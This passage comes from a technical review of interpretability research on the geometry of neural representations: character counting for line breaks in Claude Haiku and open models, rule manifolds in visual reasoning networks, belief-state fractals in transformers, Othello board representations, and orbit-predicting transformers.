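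Their other reason is that a curve can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable with shorter activations. Suppose that neighbouring counts must be at least $\delta$ apart for later layers to distinguish them despite noise. On a straight line starting at zero, the activation for a count of 150 would have length $150\delta$, and transformers work badly with such large differences in length. If the same 150 points went once round a circle, each activation would have length $24\delta$. If they went round three equal circles in separate planes, once, twice and three times respectively, the length would fall to $11\delta$. The real curve need not close, because a count is not cyclic, but bending it shortens the activations in the same way.

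### Why the curve ripples

Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. That takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. Gurnee and colleagues worked out what happens with fewer, using positions on a closed ring so that the eigenvectors of the similarity table are waves, as they are for the months. The best approximation in five dimensions, measured by squared error, keeps a constant and the waves that go round once and twice. If the ideal similarity has a very narrow peak, these have nearly equal strength, and the similarity between two positions at an angle $\theta$ becomes

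$$\tfrac15\,(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta).$$

| Distance round the ring | Ideal similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/10 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again, an effect that engineers call ringing. In a three-dimensional plot, the same waves appear as ripples in the ring. For Haiku's character counts, ringing appears in the similarities within each set of vectors: the average activations, the probe directions and the directions of the sparse features. Since the features come from training a dictionary rather than from PCA, the ringing isn't just a product of the plots.

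Haiku's curve is close to optimal by this standard, because waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. Some of the difference comes from the widening ranges at higher counts. But the standard is the researchers' own, and it doesn't show that training produced ripples because they save dimensions. Word statistics can produce similar ripples in the representation of the months without any pressure to save dimensions.

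In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side, and made all other pairs repel each other. The points settled into a rippled curve. The boundary heads also need a linear map that moves every point one step along the curve. Curves made of waves have such a map, because each wave only has to rotate, but most rippled curves don't. So the need to pack many counts into a few dimensions explains the ripples but not why the model can compute with them so easily.

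### Deciding whether the word fits

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. Adding the two representations keeps them separate, so a later layer can compare them with one linear projection. When the average vectors for the two quantities are added in pairs, a plane separates the combinations that need a newline from those that don't.

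On real text, the plane from Gurnee and colleagues had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that given one token that should be followed by a newline and one that should not, it ranks the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because the researchers used the true next word to compute the averages, while Haiku sometimes predicts a different one.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the earlier ones, because the researchers did not move activations across the plane to see whether the prediction changed. They also expect the real mechanism to be more complicated, since many words span several tokens. The model does not seem to have a general rule that moves probability to the newline from every word that is too long for the line. Removing the newlines from a prompt also changed its predictions in other ways.

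How the model estimates the width from several earlier lines is also unknown. It could use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones.

### Making the model miscount

Gurnee and colleagues used this mechanism to mislead the model. They noticed that some counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, can also attend to the string "@@". In listings of source code changes, "@@" separates parts of a line, so counting from there may make sense. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model failed to predict the newline.

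They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, but a few, mostly strings from computer code, lowered it a lot. Those few also tended to draw more attention away from the newline. "@@" also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

It is impressive that the researchers used their account of the mechanism to find a new error. But strings from code, such as "@@", may also make the text look like code, in which long lines are common, and this could lower the newline's probability without affecting the count. The researchers could separate the two explanations by stopping the counting heads from attending to "@@" and checking whether the newline prediction recovers.

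### How the researchers found the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching but made little progress. They had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, and had not expected the model to store the width only on newline tokens.

A linear probe applied after the second layer predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model's representations of the counts lie on a curve. As with years and latitudes, a linear probe can predict a steadily rising number from points on a curve, so its accuracy would not have revealed the shape.

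An attribution graph, which shows how features increase or reduce each other's activity on one prompt, connected features for the length of the previous line to the newline prediction. In the attention step, the strongest pair was a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters and a feature for current character counts of 35 to 50. Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested that they were parts of a continuous curve.

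At first, dozens of features seemed to be vaguely about newlines. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on the artificially wrapped text. A geometric description then simplified the explanation, because a single rotation could replace a long list of interactions between features.

### Counting in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The accuracy figures for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 in this table are ranges for the whole family:

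| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 18 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 |

Model size alone does not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the differences arose because the models saw different amounts of fixed-width text in training.

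How well a probe recovers the character count does not always match how well the model predicts newlines. The probe does about equally well on the two Pythia models, yet the larger one predicts newlines nearly twice as often. The probe does poorly on Gemma-3-4B, although every Gemma 3 model that T-Tech tested is good at the task. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, and it notes that the probe results are correlational.

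In most of these models, the average activations again form something like a helix. T-Tech found that the averages rotate in the plane of the first two principal components with a period of 154 to 155 characters in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It connects this to the clock-style accounts of addition.

But PCA may have produced the period, because it finds waves that fit the length of any sequence in which similarity fades with distance. Applying the same fit to a random walk of 150 positions gives a period of about 184. If similarity instead fades exponentially, the period falls towards 150 as the fading gets faster. All of T-Tech's values are in this range, including the 177 for GPT-2. Repeating the analysis on counts from 1 to 100 would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a period produced by PCA would shrink to about 103, while one built into the model would stay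 the same.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) deleted three principal components at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. This made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width they tested, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. So an open model uses this subspace too, regardless of the status of the period.

They then trained a small set of extra weights to bring the activations at layer 5 closer to a perfect helix, without ever training on the model's predictions. For comparison, they trained another set in the usual way, on where the newlines should go:

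| Training | Fit to a perfect helix ($R^2$) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| On newline predictions | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| On the helix only | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the helix alone nearly halved the error, but the model with the most accurate line breaks had a much less perfect helix. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. The helix's shape therefore accounts for little of the improvement. Matching the helix may have required the extra weights to compute a more accurate count, and later layers may have read that count from other parts of the activation.

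The same thing happened with month arithmetic. Training Llama's circles for decimal addition raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than ordinary training did. But copying the improved circles into the original model gave an accuracy of only 37.3%.

### Other ordered quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (July 2026), Bassi and Tomar asked whether two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent other ordered quantities on similar curves. They studied bracket depth, Python indentation, positions in tables and the size of numbers. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component explained over 90% of the variance between the averages. Indentation needed two or three components. The size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order along them, although probes could partly recover it.

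They conclude that a clean one-dimensional curve appears when the model can get the quantity from the current token alone. This is doubtful for brackets, because an opening bracket is usually the same token at every depth. The curve itself is also doubtful. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 was far from the rest while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and one outlier is enough to put most of the variance on a single component. Probes for bracket depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53% to 57% on new data.

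Bassi and Tomar also looked for attention heads that twist these curves. For each head, they correlated the distances between averages before and after multiplying by the head's query matrix, then subtracted the correlation from 1 to get a score. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the levels roughly in order. A pure rotation would score zero because it leaves every distance unchanged, so the measure can detect that a head distorts a curve but can miss the kind of rotation that Haiku's boundary heads perform. It also does not compare one curve with another.

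Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced each representation's components along the three main directions with those from a token with a different value. Probe accuracy fell sharply, by 49 to 67 percentage points for indentation, while replacing components along random directions barely affected it. This confirms that the information is concentrated in the three main directions. They did not test whether the replacement affects the text the models write.

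## Predicting success on new visual relations from geometry

Gurnee and colleagues explained Haiku's line breaks by tracing the computation step by step. Geometry can also support a more modest explanation, which predicts how often a network will succeed on new problems even if nobody knows how it solves them. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) tried this in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, using picture puzzles about relations such as "constant" and "progression".

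### The puzzles

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of abstract reasoning, shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The test taker chooses the picture that makes all the rows follow the same rule. Shang and colleagues built a simpler version, SimplifiedRPM, which shows one row of three panels and asks which of two other rows follows the same rule. In a "constant shape" row, every object might be a triangle while their number and position vary. The wrong choice might follow "constant number".

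Each rule applies one of ten relations to one of four attributes, which makes 40 rules. The attributes are shape, size, shade, and number or position. The relations fall into three groups:

- Progression: the value stays constant, or it rises or falls by one or two steps per panel.
- Arithmetic: the third panel's value is the sum or the difference of the first two.
- Logical: the third panel contains the values found in both of the first two panels (AND), in either (OR) or in exactly one (XOR).

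The researchers trained networks to name the rule of a single row, using 10,000 rows for each of 35 rules. They then tested the networks on puzzles built from the five withheld rules. They recorded the activations just before the final classification layer for all three rows in each puzzle. An answer counted as correct if the matching row's activations were closer to the sample's than the wrong row's were. They repeated this with 15 random choices of withheld rules.

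The researchers never withheld the same relation for two attributes at once, so a network that had not seen "constant shape" had still seen constant size, shade and number. The test therefore measures whether a network can apply a familiar relation to another attribute, which is easier than learning an unfamiliar relation.

The study compared four architectures. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional image network, and the Vision Transformer (ViT) applies attention to patches of the image. The Wild Relation Network (WReN) compares panels in pairs. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) applies the same filters across all the panels' features, so it can detect a relation regardless of the attribute. All four did better than chance on the withheld rules. SCL made the fewest errors, as its design would suggest, and ViT made the second fewest.

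### People and networks on the same puzzles

Shang and colleagues also gave puzzles from 13 pairs of rules to 25 people recruited online. The people chose wrongly 27.0% of the time, and SCL networks not trained on those rules chose wrongly 26.8% of the time. Pairs that were harder for people tended to be harder for SCL, with a rank correlation of 0.62. SCL's errors correlated even more strongly, at 0.90, with how long people took to answer. No other network's errors had a significant positive correlation with people's errors.

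The match is looser when the rules are grouped by relation. Averaging the published human error rates gives 18% for progression, 20% for arithmetic and 37% for logical rules, so people found arithmetic nearly as easy as progression. Arithmetic was about as hard as logic for SCL, which was tested on the full set of rules. The human puzzles left out size and shade, and people scored close to chance on four of the 13 pairs.

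### From clouds of points to an error rate

A rule manifold is the set of activations produced by all the rows that follow one rule. It differs from the weekday circle, where each position stands for a different value of a concept. The points on a rule manifold are spread out because the rows differ in everything except the rule, and they usually form something more like a cloud than a curve.

Suppose that the sample row $s$ and the correct choice $c$ follow rule $a$, and the wrong choice $w$ follows rule $b$. The answer is wrong if $s$ is closer to $w$ than to $c$. Let $d$ be the distance between the two manifolds' centroids, and let $R_a^2$ and $R_b^2$ be the average squared distance of each manifold's points from its centroid. On average, the squared distance to the wrong choice exceeds the squared distance to the correct one by

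$$d^2 + R_b^2 - R_a^2 .$$

The error rate depends on how large this margin is compared with its variation from puzzle to puzzle. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, had worked out this signal-to-noise ratio for recognising new kinds of object from a few examples. Its main terms are

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac12\,\frac{d^2/R_a^2 + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{1/(mD_a) + O_b/m + O_a}},$$

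where $m$ is the number of examples of each class. In the puzzles $m$ is 1, because each choice is a single example of its rule. The predicted error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR, which is 50% for an SNR of 0, 16% for 1 and 2.3% for 2.

The formula has four ingredients:

- The signal, $d^2/R_a^2$, is the squared distance between the centroids relative to the size of manifold $a$.
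- The bias, $R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1$, is negative when manifold $a$ is the larger of the two. Points in a widely spread cloud are far from each other, so a point from a more compact cloud can easily be closer.
- The dimension, $D_a = (\sum_i R_i^2)^2 / \sum_i R_i^4$, is the effective number of directions in which the manifold varies, where $R_i^2$ is its variance along principal direction $i$. In high dimensions, the distances between points in a cloud are all nearly the same, so there is less chance variation.
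- The overlaps, $O_a$ and $O_b$, are the signal multiplied by the share of each manifold's variance that lies along the line between the centroids. Variation in that direction moves points towards or away from the other manifold.

As a starting case, take two manifolds of equal size with a signal of 0.4, a dimension of 25 and no overlap. Each of the other rows in this table changes one thing:

| Case | SNR | Predicted error |
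|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 16% |
| Signal doubled to 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Dimension quadrupled to 100 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| $R_b^2$ is 80% of $R_a^2$ | 0.5 | 31% |
| 5% of each manifold's variance lies between the centroids | 0.71 | 24% |

In the fourth case, the error drops to 3% if the sample comes from rule $b$ instead. Sorscher and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry in a network that had to recognise new flowers from one example. When choosing between prairie gentian and plumbago, it identified prairie gentian correctly 87% of the time but plumbago only 44% of the time.

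More examples reduce most of the noise, and five of each class would lower the starting error to 1.3%. But in the last case, even unlimited examples would leave an error of 8%, because the sample itself varies along the line between the centroids.

With a single example, the terms missing from the short formula can matter. If the manifolds in the starting case were bell-shaped clouds that varied in the same 25 directions, using the exact variance would replace $1/D_a$ under the square root with $3/D_a$, and the predicted error would be 28%. Shang and colleagues print the formula without the factor of ½, apparently by mistake. Without that factor, the predicted error for the starting case would be 2.3%.

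### How well the predictions held

Each choice of five withheld rules makes 20 ordered pairs, so the 15 choices gave 300 tests of the formula for each network. The researchers measured the error on 500 puzzles per pair and plotted it against the predicted curve. The points lie close to the curve for all four architectures, although the researchers report no number for the quality of the fit.

The SNR predicts error only in a limited sense. Calculating it requires the network's activations for many rows that follow the withheld rules, so it cannot forecast the error on a new rule before examples are available. With those same rows, the researchers could also measure the error directly. The activations fully determine the answers, since the puzzle is solved by comparing distances. The result shows that a few summary numbers are enough to estimate the error, so the detailed shapes of the manifolds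 matter little.

The formula is more useful for explaining why some rules are harder than others. In all four networks, the differences in difficulty between progression, arithmetic and logical rules mostly followed the signal. ResNet, WReN and ViT had trouble applying arithmetic rules to new attributes, even though they classified the arithmetic rules in their training set more accurately than the logical ones. In ResNet and WReN, the withheld arithmetic rules had a weaker signal than the withheld logical ones. Dimension was a poor guide to difficulty, since progression rules had the lowest dimension in ResNet and ViT despite their low error.

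### Why dimension fell as the signal rose

During training, the signal for withheld rules tended to rise as the dimension of their manifolds fell. Shang and colleagues propose that the networks compress every rule manifold, including those of withheld rules, into the directions that distinguish the training rules. In all four networks, the variance of the training activations dropped sharply after the 35th principal component. This drop is to be expected, because at most 35 directions can affect the classification layer's 35 outputs.

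To test the proposal, the researchers measured how much of each withheld rule's variance lay in those 35 directions. These are the average rank correlations over the course of training:

| Network | Signal and dimension | Signal and variance within the 35 directions |
|---|---|---|
| SCL | −0.77 | 0.90 |
| ViT | −0.37 | 0.38 |
| WReN | −0.41 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

Shang and colleagues describe compression as a general mechanism, but the evidence is strong only for SCL. In ResNet, both averages are within about one standard error of zero.

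They also describe the pattern as a trade-off, since the formula rewards high dimension. But the signal and the dimension both depend on the manifold's size. If the manifolds are equally large and do not overlap, the SNR is half of

$$\frac{d^2}{R_a^2}\sqrt{D_a} = \frac{d^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^4}} .$$

Removing variation in any direction makes the right-hand side larger, provided the centroids stay where they are. Suppose a manifold has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions and $d^2$ is 40. The signal is 0.4 and the SNR is 2. If the network removes the variation in 75 of those directions, the dimension falls to 25, but the signal rises to 1.6 and the SNR to 4. High dimension therefore helps only when the total variation is fixed. This may be why SCL generalised best even though training reduced its dimension and increased that of the other three networks.

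### Training for better geometry

Shang and colleagues then trained SCL to improve the geometry directly. Their SNR loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SNR}} = \sum_{(a,b)} e^{-\mathrm{SNR}_a},$$

summed over pairs of training rules. The exponential gives the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate.

Compared with ordinary training, the new objective gave the manifolds of the withheld rules higher dimension and less overlap while keeping the signal fairly strong. However, its error of 16.2% was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary training. Prototypical loss, an established method that pulls examples of a class towards their average, had a higher error of 22.7%.

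The improvement in the training rules' geometry carried over only partly to the withheld rules. Pairs of training rules reached an average SNR of 9.66, at which the formula predicts almost no errors. For a single pair, an error of 16% would correspond to an SNR of about 1. A network can therefore almost perfectly separate the rules it has learned but separate new ones much less well.

### What the formula leaves unexplained

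The formula explains the success of one particular readout, which the researchers perform themselves by comparing distances. They did not intervene on the activations, and the networks' own classification layer has no output for a withheld rule. A different readout could have a different error rate on the same activations. Sorscher and colleagues found that with up to about eight examples, comparing a new point with class averages works about as well as a more sophisticated linear classifier, but the linear classifier does better with more examples. Their theory treats each manifold as an ellipsoid and assumes that the network's representations stay fixed while it learns the new class.

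Shang and colleagues measured the geometry of each layer and found that the SNR in SCL rose sharply at its second-to-last layer. This indicates where the rules become separable, but not which operations separate them or how a network detects that three panels contain the same shape.

Good separation also does not show that a network represents "constant" as one relation across attributes. The formula only requires manifolds such as those for "constant shape" and "progression number" to be far apart. One could test for a shared representation by checking whether the displacement from "constant shape" to "progression shape" matches the one from "constant size" to "progression size", as in word analogies.

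### Other tests of the theory

Sorscher and colleagues first tested the theory on ResNet-50, using 1,000 kinds of object for training and 1,000 new ones for testing. With one example of each, the network chose correctly between two new kinds 92.0% of the time, and the formula closely matched the errors for individual pairs in five-example tests. It also matched errors calculated from the activity of 168 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The monkeys' overall accuracy through the stages of visual processing resembled that of artificial networks, but the underlying geometry differed, with dimension falling and then rising in the monkeys, whereas in the networks it rose in the early layers and then fell.

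*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the theory to brain scans of people looking at pictures. Differences in accuracy between regions of the visual cortex came from the distance between manifold centres, whereas in most layers of artificial networks they came from manifold dimension.

The balance between the terms also depends on the task. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to tasks that depend on the same underlying variables. Strong signal and low noise matter most when there are few examples, but with many examples it becomes more important for different variables to lie along separate directions, away from the noise. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a study that used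 one formula with four geometric properties to account for generalisation in artificial networks and in data from rats and monkeys.

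## Hidden Markov processes, Othello boards and planetary orbits

In the picture puzzles, a network had to work out a rule from panels it could see, but many sequences depend on a hidden state that never appears in them. The legal moves in a board game depend on where the pieces are, and a planet's next position depends on the force acting on it, though a list of past moves or positions includes neither. A network that predicts such a sequence well may have learned to represent the hidden state. Researchers have looked for such representations in networks trained on random processes they designed, on the board game Othello and on planetary orbits.

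### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov process is a random source of symbols. At each step it moves to a hidden state (possibly the same one) and outputs a symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the state it was in. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then outputs its new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

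Let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another while outputting the letter $x$. When the observer sees $x$, Bayes' rule changes the belief $\eta$ to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one third for each state and sees an A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The process may then move, which changes the probabilities to 0.7725 for the first state and 0.1138 for each of the others. If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies each state's probability by the probability of a B in that state, which gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing by their sum gives a belief of (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

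| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 fix a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter seen, A, B or C, maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. The possible beliefs after many letters therefore form three shrunken copies of the whole pattern, one for each possible last letter, and each copy contains three smaller copies. This makes the pattern a fractal, and Shai and colleagues could draw it without looking at any network.

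### Looking for the fractal in a transformer

They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter from up to ten earlier ones. They then used linear regression to map the last layer's activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely resembled the predicted fractal.

The regression had little freedom to produce the fractal by itself, because it had only 195 parameters and there are 59,049 ten-letter sequences alone. A regression fitted to a random 20% of the data worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design.

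Mess3 is a weaker test of whether the network represents more than its prediction of the next letter. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and similar formulas hold for B and C. Accurate predictions therefore form a smaller copy of the fractal formed by the state probabilities.

In other processes, different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same prediction for the next digit. For example, one source repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, in that order. An observer who has seen only "01" can be sure that the random digit comes next. For an observer who has seen only "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but for the digit after that, the chance is 100% for the first observer and 25% for the second. A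 network that didn't keep these two beliefs distinct would make worse predictions later.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that outputs two random bits, then a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The regression could not recover the belief states from any single layer, but it could from the joined activations of all the layers. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The last layer only has to predict the next bit, so it can lose distinctions that earlier layers keep for use at later positions.

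This is good evidence that the network separates the belief states, but weaker evidence about their arrangement. The joined layers have at least 256 coordinates, so a linear map could put the average activations for 36 states into almost any arrangement. Good prediction does not require this geometry either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

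They did not test whether their networks use the geometry to update beliefs, and their processes had only three to five hidden states. For natural language or a real board game, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold only a compressed version.

### How attention builds the shape

Bayes' rule updates the previous belief with each new letter in order, while attention combines information from all the earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer reconciles the two.

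They found a second, different fractal between the attention step and the MLP. Each letter contributes a vector that points towards its own corner of a triangle. The attention weight on a letter depends almost entirely on how far back it is, and falls by a constant factor per step. The sum approximates

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the letter at position $s$. Each letter adds the correction that would be right if it were the only letter seen.

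With the Mess3 probabilities above, the corrections for "AB" are (0.439, −0.220, −0.220) for the A and (−0.258, 0.517, −0.258) for the B. Adding them to one third for each state gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), but the correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The negative value puts the point outside the triangle, because the sum leaves out the interaction between the two letters. After the MLP, the activations match the correct belief fractal.

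The formula also predicts the attention weights, the vectors that attention moves and the starting vectors for the letters, and these predictions closely matched the trained network. When a process changes state very often, a letter's influence should alternate between positive and negative with distance. A single attention head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights are never negative, but Piotrowski and colleagues found that several heads together can. Their account links the geometry to operations in the network, which the regression alone could not do.

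### Beliefs about a list of numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* applied a similar idea to Llama 3.2 1B, a language model not trained on the process in question. The researchers gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation held at 100, the activations followed a smooth, curved path.

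When the mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly. Its predictions also became too spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, which is consistent with a period of uncertainty about the source. In a steady list, 100 numbers determine the mean to within about 10, so the curve mostly tracks the model's best estimate rather than its uncertainty about it.

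The researchers then tried to steer the predicted mean from 300 to 500. Moving the last layer's activation along the straight line towards the average for 700 made the predictions much too wide, while following the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

Only a normalisation step and a linear map come after the last layer, so this intervention is almost a direct edit of the output. The shape of normal distributions alone cannot explain the result. For a mean of $\mu$, the ideal logit for the number $n$ is $-(n-\mu)^2/(2\cdot100^2)$ plus a constant. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the logits for a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation, so the straight line should have worked. The extra width must come from the normalisation step or from ways Llama's predictions differ from a normal curve, such as heavier tails. Steering in a middle layer would better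 test how the model forms its estimate.

### A board that the model never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves determines the position, but finding the colour of the disc on a square may require following many flips.

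Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style transformer only on lists of Othello moves, and it learned to predict legal ones. Nonlinear probes trained on the model's activations identified the contents of each square well, while linear probes did poorly. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The model therefore uses the board information in its activations, at least in the positions they tested.

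*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. If "mine" is $+1$ and "yours" is $-1$, and black to move is $+1$ and white to move is $-1$, then the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with $+1$ meaning black. No weighted sum of the two numbers always equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them. Linear probes worked once they were trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Adding vectors to the activations was then enough to change the model's representation of the board and the moves it predicted.

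The same activations can therefore look tangled or simple depending on the labels a researcher chooses, which limits what a failed linear probe can show.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe can recover the Othello board even from a model with one layer. This is surprising if the model has to replay the game move by move, since one layer leaves little room for a long chain of steps. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report matching the models' learned features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models. The board representation is therefore not peculiar to one network, though its presence does not show how the models compute it.

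### One board from many local rules

In 2024, researchers who analyzed an eight-layer Othello model found evidence that it computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if the opponent has just played on one square and owns the square two places along the row, the disc between them now belongs to the opponent. The researchers could not exclude the possibility that the model also has a single compact algorithm, but they thought separate rules were more likely.

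This is consistent with the probes and edits, which show that the activations contain the board and that later layers use it to choose moves. The local rules concern how the model computes the board. Dozens of them can contribute to a single direction for "this disc is mine". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had also found hints that the model uses more than one circuit to predict legal moves late in the game.

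The two findings lead to different expectations about unusual positions, and calling both kinds of model a "world model" hides this difference. A model that had learned a single rule for flipping discs and applied it everywhere would be right on any legal board. A model with separate rules for different parts of the board could be wrong wherever it saw too few examples in training, and it could get one square wrong while getting similar squares elsewhere right.

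### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Newton explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

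The researchers then trained the model further (fine-tuned it) to output the gravitational force on a planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between the planet and its star. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The formulas were nonsense, such as a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

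Vafa and colleagues got a different formula for each of five sets of simulated systems, and they describe the model as behaving as if it had constructed a different law for each set. But the sets were random samples from the same test data, and one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The differences among the formulas show that no short formula fits the predictions well, but they aren't evidence that the model constructed five laws.

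The comparison may also seem unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. The model could hardly have learned the mass from the positions, while the simpler method received it. To partly address this, Vafa and colleagues scaled the force vectors so that the largest in each orbit was 1, and when they tested the size of the force, they included two values from every test orbit in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals the ratio of the masses, and again did not recover Newton's law.

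### Testing what a model learns next

The force experiment tests one quantity. To test for a whole world model, Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several. They argue that a model whose knowledge is organised around a hidden state should generalise from a few examples according to that state.

The probe has four steps:

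1. Create many small data sets in which the label depends only on the true state. For orbits, the researchers made 100 data sets with 100 examples each.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each data set.
3. Ask all the copies for predictions on the same new inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions across the copies.

For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the measure of similarity is

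$$I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big],$$

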